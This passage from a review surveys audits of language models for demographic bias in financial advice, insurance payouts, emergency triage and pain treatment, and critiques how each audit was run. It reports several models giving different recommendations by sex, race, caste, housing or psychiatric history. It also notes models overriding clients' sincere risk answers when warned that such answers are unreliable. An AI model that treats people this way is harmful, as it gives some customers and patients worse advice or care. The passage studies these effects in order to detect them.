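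The researchers corrected for multiple comparisons within groups of 24 and report that the stricter Bonferroni method leaves their main conclusions unchanged. By their own p-values, though, three of GPT-4o's seven results would fail that test, including the study's only gap between men and women ($128 in men's favour) and its only gap in payouts favouring non-binary claimants. If the correction covered all 432 comparisons, the single results from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would fail too. The remaining results are fairly good evidence of a quirk in one old model, GPT-4o.

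### Seven chatbots and three questions

Written advice is harder to test than a payout because the answers are longer and vary more. In a study for the *Journal of Financial Planning*, Cude, Nicolini and Chatterjee (2026) put three questions to seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. According to Quartz (2026), the researchers used the free versions and sent all the prompts within one week in August 2025.

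The questions covered emergency savings, retirement withdrawals and investments. In the investment scenario, a 30-year-old with a low risk tolerance, an unemployed spouse and two children has $300,000 to invest. The researchers changed only the race or sex of the person in the prompt, comparing a white man, a white woman and an African American man.

DeepSeek recommended putting 75% of the African American man's portfolio in bonds, compared with 30% for both white clients. Meta AI, by contrast, recommended the largest share of stocks for the African American man. University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* adds that ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds when the scenarios involved women or African Americans, while Claude recommended $37,500 for everyone.

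Whether these differences are evidence of bias depends on how often the researchers asked each question. The abstract by Cude and colleagues describes two steps, one with the original prompts and one with the race or sex changed, and mentions no repeats. If they asked only once per identity, the study can't separate bias from random variation. For example, if a chatbot picked at random between two standard portfolios for cautious investors and answered each of three clients once, the African American man would get a different portfolio from the other two a quarter of the time. DeepSeek produced this pattern. Across seven chatbots and three questions, a few such patterns would be unsurprising.

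Quartz reports one statistically significant difference, and it is between chatbots, whose recommended emergency funds ranged from $19,500 to $37,500. That matters to someone choosing a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether any of them discriminates between customers.

Reports of the study also disagree about the chatbots' advice on retirement withdrawals. Quartz says two chatbots suggested withdrawing 5% a year for some demographic profiles and 4% for others. The university says all seven recommended 4% to everyone. White, in *AI Financial Advice May Be More Dangerous Than You Think*, says two chatbots recommended 5% but does not tie this to race or sex.

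Even if DeepSeek's 45-point difference is real, it is unclear who got the worse advice. The client had asked for low risk, and 75% in bonds arguably suits that request better than 30%. White treats excessive caution as the likelier error, since the chatbots recommended only 15% to 40% in stocks and a common rule of thumb suggests 70% for a 30-year-old. The researchers needed to set a standard for good advice before comparing the answers. They also needed perhaps 20 answers per identity, which they could have collected in an afternoon.

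### The "bias rates" in an Indian dataset

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) contains far more answers, though from only one model. GPT-4o gave financial advice to 31,734 invented Indian customers, described by explicit labels for characteristics such as sex, age, education, employment and caste. It answered each distinct prompt once.

A second model then compared the answers given to men and women who matched in everything else. Of the 702 pairs that varied sex without mentioning caste or district, it labeled about 96% as biased.

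This rate probably measures how much GPT-4o's answers vary as well as how it treats women. Two long answers to the same open question will nearly always differ in wording and emphasis, and a judge asked to look for bias can mistake those differences for it. GPT-4o told one man in the dataset to open an account with a good interest rate and no minimum balance, and told the matching woman to use a local bank or post office. It might have given the same man the post office advice on a second try. Mahajan could have tested this by giving the judge pairs of answers to the same customer, with one answer in each pair falsely labelled as a woman's. If the judge had called 90% of those pairs biased, a rate of 96% would be very weak evidence that GPT-4o treats women differently.

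Human reviewers agreed with 97% of the judge's verdicts in a sample of 200. This is limited evidence that the judge is reliable, because someone who called every pair biased without reading it would have agreed with the judge almost as often.

#### What the rupee figures show

The headline figures are also hard to interpret. The prompts never mentioned the customers' finances, so GPT-4o guessed how much money each customer had before following its advice and how much they would have afterwards. By its estimates, men ended up with 46.8% more than women. Men had an average of 99,300 rupees more than women before the advice and 123,300 more afterwards, so only about a fifth of the final gap arose from the advice.

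Age explains much of the rest. The table shows how much more GPT-4o expected men to have after the advice.

| Age of the customer | Men's average lead over women |
|---|---|
| 18 | 5,600 rupees |
| 25 | 3,300 rupees |
| 30 | −900 rupees |
| 70 | 399,900 rupees |

Mahajan reports that naming the customer's district cut the gap from 46.8% to 7.9%, and takes this as a sign that the model relies less on sex when it knows where someone lives. However, every customer in the district data was 25. Among 25-year-olds, the gap was only 3.6% when the prompt did not mention a district, so naming the district probably did not reduce it.

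Simple word counts provide better evidence about the advice itself. In the 11,655 pairs with a district, 42.9% of answers to men mentioned risky assets such as shares, compared with 33.5% of answers to women. A gap that large across so many pairs is unlikely to be due to chance. The measure is crude, since the list of risky words includes "options", which can also mean choices.

Caste made a bigger difference. GPT-4o mentioned government schemes in 34% of its answers to General-category customers and 71% of its answers to members of the Scheduled Castes, historically the most excluded groups. Some Indian schemes are reserved for disadvantaged castes, so part of the gap may reflect appropriate tailoring. An auditor would have to check which customers qualified for the schemes that GPT-4o named.

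### When the same client answers twice

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) kept the customer the same and changed one answer on a questionnaire, whereas the studies described so far changed who the customer was. Financial advisers usually ask clients how much risk they are willing to take, and people don't answer consistently. Households in the US Survey of Consumer Finances answered this question in 2007 and again in 2009, choosing from four options. In the 3,712 households where the same person replied both times, 41% of respondents chose a different answer the second time.

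The researchers built profiles of 800 of these households, with their real age, education, income, net worth and savings in 2007. They sent each profile to seven models, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, and asked what share of the client's financial assets to hold in stocks. The models, all in use in late 2026, were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.7, and Mistral Large 4.

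The recommended share moved by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model, counting households whose answer stayed the same. Among households whose answer changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. When the researchers sent the identical prompt twice for 200 households, it moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

When a real client fills in the form again, the advice can vary several times more than the usual noise floor. An auditor who measured only that floor would miss this and conclude that these models give stable advice.

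The swing stayed between about 12 and 21 points when the researchers reworded the prompt, and setting the temperature to zero made no detectable difference. Some people may have changed their minds because the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys, but the swing was still 11 to 18 points when the researchers used answers that 171 people in Switzerland and Germany had given six months apart, with no crisis in between.

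#### How far the advice should move

Some movement is right, because a changed answer may reflect a changed attitude. Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much weight a change in the answer deserves with the formula

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, measured as the correlation between people's two answers (0.47). R² is the share of the variation in answers that the client's age, wealth and other facts predict (0.21). This gives λ = 0.33, so when a client's answer moves up one level, the adviser should raise its estimate of the client's true attitude by only a third of a level.

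By this standard, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they should have. This estimate is much less certain than the measured swings. It assumes that a model shows its full response to a client's attitude when the prompt describes the answer as very reliable, which nobody can verify. It also depends heavily on the assumed reliability, ρ. If the true reliability were 0.8, which is higher than that of any single question of this kind the researchers knew of, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be close to the standard and the other six models would move their advice 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as they should.

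#### Why younger clients got less stable advice

Averaged over the seven models, the swing was twice as large for clients under 40 as for those aged 60 or over.

| | Under 40 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who changed their answer | 50% | 31% |
| Movement in advice for each level the answer changed | About 32 points | 24 to 26 points |
| Average swing across all clients in the group | 20.4 points | 10.0 points |

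Younger clients changed their answers about 1.6 times as often, and each change moved their advice about 1.3 times as far. The product of these two ratios accounts for the whole difference.

The second factor does involve the client's age. The models limit how much older clients hold in stocks, even those who say they will take any risk, so the advice these clients get can vary less. Such a limit is reasonable for an adviser to set.

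The first factor can make advice less reliable for one group even when the adviser applies the same rule to everyone, regardless of identity. For example, an adviser might consider only the risk question and recommend 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks for its four answers. If half the clients in one group choose an adjacent answer when asked again, the recommended share for that group will change by an average of 15 percentage points. If only 30% of another group do so, the average change will be 9 points.

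A paired test that swaps names or ages would miss this because it holds the risk answer fixed. The problem resembles disparate impact in structure, and the auditor needs evidence about how real customers answer. A company could get that evidence from its own returning clients. The 47,264 model requests for the main audit and its checks cost Bakshi and colleagues about $98.

Poorer clients also got less stable advice, with a swing of 17.1 points in the bottom third by net worth and 11.2 in the top third. Much of this difference arose because poorer clients were younger. Once the researchers adjusted for age, income and education, the effect of wealth was too small to distinguish from zero. They left out households with less than $5,000 in financial assets, so the results don't cover the poorest clients.

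The researchers measured only the recommendations, so their results don't show how much money anyone would lose. An unstable recommendation might cost a young client a lot over forty years, or nothing if the client ignores it.

#### A warning and a question

Telling models that the client's answer is unreliable reduced the swing for most of them, but it also led models to override sincere answers. The average stock allocation for clients who had refused to take any financial risk rose from 4% to 22%.

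The researchers then tested whether asking the client works better. For 200 households, they showed the models a previous answer and a new one that was one level away. In one version the client said the new answer was a mistake, and in the other the client said the change was deliberate. Good advice should reflect the new answer only if the change was deliberate.

| What the model received | Movement after a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change, compared with no remedy |
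|---|---|---|
| The two answers only | 33.5 points | 100% |
| A warning that answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 52% |
| A clarifying question and the client's reply | 1.9 points | 112% |

The question clearly worked better than the warning, but the test was easy because the researchers wrote both the question and an unambiguous reply. In practice, a client might answer "I'm not sure", and an assistant might not ask at all. Still, a deployer could easily add such a question to its assistant and measure the effect.

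### Weighing positive, null and reversed findings

Counting the studies for and against bias would be misleading, because they tested different tasks, cues and generations of model.

The strongest evidence that models treat some loan applicants worse by race comes from 2024 models that were told the applicant's race. The 2026 evidence points to small gaps or none, and the slight differences that Vohra and Ravikiran found before correction favoured Black applicants. Current models probably treat applicants with different names about equally when given a complete application, but this is less certain when the application states the applicant's race.

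The evidence on sex and investment advice is stronger. GPT-5.2 recommended that women hold a smaller share of their money in stocks than men, and Choukhmane and colleagues attribute about a third of that gap to the gender label alone. The word counts from India, which come from an older model and a very different set of customers, support the same conclusion. Holding more stocks usually leads to more wealth after a long career, so recommending fewer is probably worse advice for young women, though it could be better for someone who needs the money in two years.

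The reversed findings are harder to explain. DeepSeek was more cautious with the African American client and Meta AI was less cautious, which could be noise or a real difference between the products. GPT-4o's higher payouts for claimants who left their gender unspecified fit no familiar pattern of prejudice. A regulator who finds a gap in one company's model should therefore be slow to assume that another company's model has one too, or that it runs in the same direction.

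The null results matter less to Rosa than they first appear. They come mostly from ratings, decisions and payouts, and none of these studies checked whether an answer left out a product the customer qualified for. The studies also tested bare models or general-purpose chatbots, not an assistant that a lender or insurer had set up for its customers. The company's instructions, documents and account data could remove a gap in the underlying model's answers, as one sentence did in the study by Bowen and colleagues, or introduce a new one.

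## Audits of medical triage and treatment answers

An auditor can learn little about the advice Rosa would read from a model's rating of a loan application. But in an emergency department, the rating largely determines how long a patient waits, so an audit that collects only numbers comes closer to measuring the service itself.

Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to level 5, for stable patients who will probably need no tests or procedures. Levels 1 and 2 depend on how much danger the patient is in, while levels 3 to 5 depend mainly on how many kinds of test or treatment the patient will probably need.

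Undertriage, which means assigning too little urgency, endangers the patient, who may wait while a heart attack gets worse. Overtriage, which means assigning too much, takes up a bed and a doctor's time that sicker people need. A model that wrongly tells ten women to stay at home has the same accuracy as one that wrongly sends ten women to hospital. But Gourabathina, a researcher who studied models' advice on whether to seek care, told MIT News that wrongly telling patients to stay at home does much more harm. An audit therefore needs to count the two kinds of error separately.

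### Labels for housing, income, race and sexual orientation

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. Each case came in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different labels for the patient's background. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

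*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that all nine models changed their recommendations depending on how the patient was labelled. They more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. They also recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for high-income patients than for low- and middle-income patients. The differences remained after correction for multiple comparisons, and no clinical guideline justified them.

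The largest published figure concerns mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients, but two accounts of it differ on the comparison. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended these assessments six to seven times as often as for other groups. Mad in America's *AI Medical Advice Biased Against Marginalized People* quotes the researchers as writing "than clinically indicated", which compares the rate with clinical need. If the second account is right and the models recommended too many assessments for everyone, the gap between LGBTQIA+ patients and others would be smaller than sixfold.

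Apart from the imaging result, these differences are mostly recommendations of more care for disadvantaged patients, which can still be worse care. For example, a gay man with a broken ankle gains nothing from a psychiatric assessment, and staff who read the recommendation may take his pain less seriously. The imaging result is also ambiguous, because the models may have ordered too few scans for poorer patients or too many for richer ones.

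### Swapping a patient's sex

Studies of human triage have repeatedly found undertriage of women, especially those with heart problems. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether models do the same. They built 9,346 pairs of cases from real visits to a Boston emergency department, changing only the patient's sex and first name. In one pair, Keisha and DeShawn are both 59, with abdominal pain, rapid breathing and identical vital signs. Five models assigned an Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level to each version.

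The net gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level minus the share in which the man did. It can be calculated from the flip rates and ratios that *EQUITRIAGE* reports.

| Model | Flip rate | Pairs with the woman rated less urgent, for each pair with the man rated less urgent | Net gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 points against women |
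| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 points against women |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 points against women, which could be chance |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 0.5 points against men, which could be chance |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 1.8 points against men |

Nemotron changed its answer nearly four times as often as DeepSeek, but Nemotron's changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out. A hospital that chose the model with the lower flip rate would pick DeepSeek, even though it is the model that treats women worse.

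Much of the flipping probably has nothing to do with sex. When the researchers removed the patient's name, age and sex, the two versions of each case became identical, but DeepSeek still gave them different levels 11.9% of the time, almost exactly its flip rate with the names and sexes included. Its tilt against women can't be noise, though, because it disappeared when the versions were identical.

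Mistral flipped on 13.5% of the identical pairs and Nemotron on 63.5%. Nemotron's figure may overstate its usual noise, since removing the patients' ages also made its ratings much less accurate. Gemini flipped on only 0.5%, so nearly all of its 11.7% was a response to the name and sex. *EQUITRIAGE* counts all five models as sensitive to sex because their flip rates exceeded a preset 5% threshold. That threshold was too low for at least DeepSeek and Mistral. The only direct repeat test used Gemini, the steadiest of the five.

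DeepSeek's gap was widest for chest pain, where it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. Sex is arguably a relevant clue, because men have more heart attacks than women of the same age. But the definitions of the ESI levels don't include sex, and a woman having a heart attack needs treatment just as quickly as a man.

Gemini's pattern by age also differed from the one seen in human care. In one large study, women under 50 hospitalized with heart attacks died more than twice as often as men of the same age, and the gap narrowed among older patients. Gemini showed no disadvantage for women aged 18 to 44, but its ratio was 2.13 for those aged 65 and over. An auditor who tested only young women, because human doctors seem to fail them most, would have missed the disadvantage for older women.

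#### Remedies that worked for one model and not another

Telling the models to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's almost unchanged at 2.12. The same instruction raised GPT-4.1 nano's flip rate from 9.9% to 38.1%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced all five models' agreement with the nurses' original levels. With that prompt, Gemini put 93% of patients at level 1.

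A hospital that checked only its own admission figures could miss DeepSeek's bias. Among patients whom DeepSeek put at the same triage level, men's and women's rates of needing admission differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. This is probably because a net change in about 4% of cases barely moves these averages, though a paired test can detect it.

### A model trained on nurses' past decisions

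A model trained to imitate staff decisions can also learn the staff's bias. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, used such a model to look for bias in nurses' decisions. They trained it on records from Bordeaux University Hospital to predict the urgency level that nurses had assigned. They then had a second model rewrite each patient's notes as if the patient were the opposite sex, and compared the first model's predictions for the two versions.

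The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely to get a less urgent level than the male version. When the researchers repeated the process with the Boston hospital's records, the gap was 2.2 points. It disappeared in a model they retrained on records with the markers of sex removed.

*EQUITRIAGE* describes its gaps as much larger than the Bordeaux team's earlier estimate of 2.1%, but it compares a ratio with a percentage. On the same scale, Gemini's net gap of 1.7 points falls between the Bordeaux and Boston results, and only DeepSeek's is clearly larger.

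The Bordeaux result is weaker evidence about the nurses than about the model. Nurses see how a patient looks and moves, and may record only part of it. The average difference was also tiny, about a hundredth of a triage level. Guerra-Adames and colleagues present the result as a reason to investigate further, which seems right. It is a more direct warning for hospitals that plan to train an assistant on their own triage records, because the assistant may reproduce any disparity in those records.

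The study also found that contradictory records can distort an audit. When the researchers changed the sex in the written notes but not in the separate sex field, the model shifted towards more urgent levels by 10 to 12 points, whether the change was from male to female or female to male. Changing only the field shifted it towards less urgent levels by 3.8 points, again for both swaps. The contradictions produced effects several times larger than the gap between men and women, so an auditor who misses a single "she" could measure the effect of the contradiction instead of the bias.

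### Ten open models and children's triage

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that a hospital could run on its own computers. It used 352 real emergency department visits by children and repeated the audit on 245 teaching cases. The models rated each case first without additions, then with one added phrase about the family's race, language, insurance, housing, previous visits or other circumstances. Their instructions were to ignore such facts unless they changed the clinical urgency.

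The added phrases changed 16.02% of the ratings from the basic version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model. After the researchers trained it on triage cases, the rate fell to 5.27%, the lowest of the ten tested. Larger models and medical models were not consistently steadier, so a hospital can't rely on a medical model to give the same rating when irrelevant details are added.

These rates don't measure disadvantage, because the researchers compared each phrase with no phrase at all. A change after "commercially insured" therefore counts the same as a change after "uninsured". An auditor testing whether insurance affects a child's priority would compare those two versions with each other. Some of the added facts could also be relevant. A child who left hospital last week after treatment for the same complaint may well need faster attention, and the researchers warn against reading every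 change as bias.

The lower rate after training is consistent with the Bordeaux findings. Training on triage cases can teach a model to ignore an added sentence about insurance and also to copy any differences in how nurses triage girls and boys.

### Pain ratings and opioids

In the United States, doctors undertreat pain in Black and Hispanic patients compared with white patients. Young and Matthews tested 17 models for the same bias, running some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 24 configurations. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose whether to offer an opioid and, for some cases, what dose. The researchers signalled race and sex with explicit labels in some versions and names in others, and compared each group with white men.

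Such an audit can easily produce an uninformative result. In one pilot, the case included the patient's own pain score, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. Copying a score involves no judgement that could be biased, so the researchers replaced the score with a description of the patient's behaviour.

In the larger of the two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. How strong this result is depends on what the models were deciding. The table covers the 50 cases written by a clinician, which provide most of the evidence.

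| Outcome | Margin on either side of zero | Comparisons shown to fall within it |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 0.25 points out of 10 | 237 of 238 |
| Offering an opioid | 10 percentage points | 229 of 238 |
| Offering an opioid | 5 percentage points | 170 of 238 |
| Choosing the high dose | 10 percentage points | 222 of 238 |
| Choosing the high dose | 5 percentage points | 118 of 238 |

Patients with chronic pain consider a change of about two points important, so the pain ratings were equal for practical purposes. The opioid results are less reassuring. In one study of emergency patients with abdominal pain, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, a gap of 11 percentage points. The audit rules out a gap that large in most but not all of its comparisons, and it often can't rule out a gap half that size. The smaller study, with six cases, could not rule out gaps of about 20 points.

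Nine of the 17 configurations that answered the 50 cases also offered an opioid to at least 95% of white men, so other groups could hardly be offered one more often. The audit can't show whether models give opioids to some patients who shouldn't have them, because the clinician recommended a low dose of an opioid in every case.

Six differences were significant when the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons only within each model and outcome. All six favoured Black patients, and all came from explicit labels. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to white men.

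The choice of model made a far bigger difference. Gemma 3 chose the high dose for 6% of white men, and Llama 3.2 chose it for 93%. Running the same Gemma model through a different service, at a different numerical precision, raised its use of the high dose by about 25 percentage points across all patients. An audit of one hospital's installation may therefore not apply to another hospital with the same model.

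### Judging by what happened to the patient

A paired test shows that two answers differ, but not which one is wrong. When DeepSeek put a man with chest pain at level 2 and the matching woman at level 3, it may have undertriaged her or overtriaged him. The nurses' original levels can't fully settle which, because they may contain the bias being tested for.

One alternative is to use patients' outcomes, as in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization* (Jarrett, Yun and colleagues, 2026), an audit cited by Young and Matthews. In that audit, psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use, frequent emergency visits and age led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not.

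Suppose a mention of schizophrenia moves a patient with chest pain behind someone who goes home the same day, and the patient with chest pain later needs intensive care. The outcomes show who needed help sooner, which comparing two model answers can't show. Guerra-Adames and colleagues point out that outcomes are still an imperfect standard, because triage staff can only use what is known on arrival. A patient may deteriorate for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

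A psychiatric condition can count as a disability, so a hospital whose assistant gives psychiatric patients lower priority could face a claim under Section 1557. Homelessness is not a protected characteristic under that law, although homeless patients may be at just as much risk.

### Why the audits disagree

Differences in model age explain only part of the conflict between these findings. GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment depending on a patient's race and sex, while the late-2026 pain audit found no such pattern in newer models. But several models in that audit date from 2024 and early 2025 and showed no clear gap, whereas Gemini 3 Flash, which is newer than those, undertriaged women in *EQUITRIAGE*.

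The task probably matters more. In the pain audit, the clinical case explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in each model's ratings, which left little for identity to explain. Triage involves more borderline cases. In both the Bordeaux and the Boston data, the difference between male and female versions was largest at level 3, the middle of the scale, and negligible among the most critical patients. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) also found triage preferences that depended on the combination of sex and race and appeared only in some clinical contexts, so averaging over all cases can hide gaps like these.

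Omar and colleagues found more urgent recommendations for patients labelled Black, and the pain audit found slightly higher ratings for them when it stated race outright. Jarrett and colleagues found no harmful effect of race, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial gap in triage when they used only names. None of these audits found that models give Black patients less urgent care than otherwise identical white patients. They disagree mainly about whether models overreact to an explicit racial label, and newer models appear to overreact much less.

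Details about a patient's life, however, can change the models' answers. Omar and colleagues and Jarrett and colleagues both found this for homelessness. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 details about patients, each in a positive and a negative form, and also found discriminatory shifts in triage. One possible explanation is that developers have trained models to be careful about race but not about a history of addiction. Nobody has tested that directly, but whatever the cause, an auditor who checks only race and sex could miss the largest effects.

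Some of the remaining disagreement comes from comparing flip rates, which include noise, with measures of who lost out.

### What written cases leave out

*EQUITRIAGE* describes its task as assigning urgency levels from text, which differs from triage because a nurse can see whether a patient is pale, struggling to breathe or unable to walk, and can listen to a relative or an ambulance crew. The researchers also chose similar numbers of cases from each level, so level 1 made up 16.8% of their sample but 5.9% of the hospital's visits. Their rates can't be converted directly into a number of patients harmed.

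A patient who types into a hospital's chatbot may leave out even more than a written case does. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji notes that models do well with information laid out like a classic case report and less well when it is incomplete or disorganised. The writer of a case has already selected the relevant symptoms. In a live conversation, the assistant has to ask for them, and it could ask one patient better questions than another. Patients' writing style can also change the advice. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that Omar's team planned to simulate longer conversations and test models in hospitals.

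An assistant connected to medical records may instead receive too much information. The records behind Hartford HealthCare's PatientGPT, for example, can include psychiatric diagnoses and past drug use that the patient never mentions in the chat. Audits that add one such detail to a short case suggest what could go wrong, but they don't show how a model would weigh that detail among years of notes.

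Equal treatment can also be unsafe. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested an early version of OpenAI's health assistant, which undertriaged serious emergencies and overtriaged mild cases, with no detectable effect of race or sex. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Gemini agreed with the nurses more often than any other model did, yet it put 78% of the patients they had assigned to level 1 at level 2. An assistant that made this mistake equally often for men and women would pass a paired test.

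Finally, the care a patient receives may differ from what the model recommended. A nurse may correct the recommendation, or may trust it more for some patients than for others. A patient at home may ignore advice to go to hospital because of the cost. To find out who waited too long for care, an auditor would need to track what the staff and the patient did after the recommendation.

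## Differences that come from customers' own wording

A paired test sends the same words under two identities, but real customers choose their own words. Few state their race or sex. When Choukhmane and colleagues asked members of the American public to write requests for financial advice, 83% of the requests did not reveal the writer's gender, even through a word like "wife". An assistant could pass every name-swapping test and still give women worse advice, because men and women may ask for different things and mention different facts.

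Some customers may get worse advice because they ask or describe themselves differently. This is a demand-side difference. Swapping the names in otherwise identical messages reveals only supply-side differences, which remain when the wording is the same.

### Separating the words from the label

Choukhmane and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults and kept the answers of 952. Each person wrote three messages to an AI adviser: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third gave a dollar amount.

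The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22. For each year of a simulated life, they picked messages by a respondent of similar age, income and employment, replaced the figures with the simulated person's own, and sent the edited messages to GPT-5.2. The simulated person followed the advice. To compare groups, the researchers ran the simulation once with only men's messages and once with only women's, keeping pay, job losses and market returns the same. They made the same kind of comparison for financial literacy and experience with AI.

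| Whose messages | Wealth at 60, compared with the other group | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women | $60,000 less (4.1%) | 2.9 points less in stocks |
| People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong | $46,000 less (4.1%) | 1.6 points less in stocks |
| People who had not recently used AI for financial guidance | $100,000 less (5.7%) | Lower savings |

These gaps could come from the messages or from GPT-5.2 guessing who wrote them. To separate these causes for gender, the researchers took the messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". Some invented figures for the recommended share in stocks show how this works.

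| | Labelled "I am a man" | Labelled "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Written by men | 70% | 68% |
| Written by women | 66% | 64% |

Changing only the label lowers the share by 2 points (the supply-side difference), and changing only the author lowers it by 4 points (the demand-side difference). The wording therefore accounts for two-thirds of the 6-point gap between 70% and 64%. A paired test would detect only the 2 points that come from the label.

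The effects add up here because the label lowers the figure by 2 points whether a man or a woman wrote the message. The researchers make the same assumption in their regression. If the last figure were 60%, the drop would be 2 points for men's messages and 6 points for women's, and an auditor should then report all four figures instead of a single split.

In the real data, a woman's message lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by 0.96 points in a single year's advice, and a female label lowered it by 0.54 points. The wording therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gap, though given the standard errors, it could account for anywhere from about half to nearly four-fifths. Both effects are much smaller than the noise. When the researchers sent identical messages five times, the recommended share in stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points.

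Labels for race had no detectable effect. Compared with a "white" label, a "Black" label changed the share in stock funds by 0.03 points and an "Asian" label changed it by −0.16. The Asian estimate is imprecise, so the true effect could be almost as large as that of gender. The respondents' wording did affect the share. Messages by Black respondents led to 0.66 points more in stock funds than messages by white respondents, and messages by Asian respondents led to 0.65 points less.

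The researchers point out that developers may have trained models to be careful with a statement like "I am Black", so the null result doesn't cover subtler cues, such as names or dialect. They reran their main simulation on Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra and found similar advice overall, but they don't describe repeating the experiment with labels.

It is also unclear how much of the demand-side gap is worse advice. Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, while women wrote more about debt and safe places for savings. Some women may have needed their money soon, and others may not have known that a diversified fund was an option.

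### Clues from earlier in the conversation

Customers can also reveal something about themselves before they ask for advice. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested this in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, using PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots. The participants had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other traits.

The researchers added the same new question to the end of each conversation, as though the person had gone on to ask it. They sent the combined text to Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B and recorded either the probability that the model would answer "yes" or the salary it suggested. They designed the questions so that the correct answer did not depend on who was asking, and a doctor checked the medical ones.

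| Subject | What the researchers compared | Some of the differences |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Whether to seek care | Both models tended to recommend care more to non-white users than to white users. Older users got this advice less often |
| Law | Whether the answer favoured the user's side | Llama 3 favoured women and non-binary users more than men |
| Politics | Whether the answer to a factual question leaned liberal or conservative | Answers leaned more liberal for women and more conservative for older users |
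| Government benefits | Whether the user was eligible | Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they qualified |
| Salaries | What starting salary to ask for | Both models suggested less for non-white users, by just over $400 at most |

In some subjects, answers to more than half the questions showed a statistically significant difference between Black and white users or between women and men, but such a difference could be a small shift in probability that left the answer unchanged. For medicine and law, the researchers had picked the questions on which each model was least certain, so its answers were easiest to shift. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so the racial differences may partly reflect region.

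In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) repeated much of this test on three other open models, including the newer Qwen3.6 27B, and added 26,521 conversations from a second collection. They recorded the models' actual answers instead of probabilities. The groups still differed significantly, but even the groups that differed most got different answers to at most two questions in 50. The largest salary gap between groups was $883.

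Individual conversations mattered far more, with suggested salaries differing by up to $20,000. The topic of the conversation was the best predictor of the suggested salary. One model suggested higher salaries after a chat about luxury travel and lower ones after a chat about budgeting or looking for a job. Younger people talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower suggestions. Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model, was also poor at guessing most of the users' traits from their conversations, so the models probably weren't inferring those traits and then discriminating.

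Given the retest, large differences between groups are unlikely in these models, at least for short answers. But if an assistant has memory, a chat last month about a tight budget could lower the salary it suggests today, and a test that starts every conversation from scratch would not detect this.

Both studies gave every user the same final question, so they tested the effect of what people had written earlier but not the effect of how they would have asked for the advice themselves.

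### Dialect, education and fluency

A customer's dialect changes the wording of the question itself. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* compared questions in African American Vernacular English with the same questions in standard English. The dialect changed OLMo 2's answers most, raising the average outcome by 4% and 8% on two tasks and lowering it by 8% on the third. Because the direction varied by task, an auditor who tested only one task could easily draw the wrong conclusion about another.

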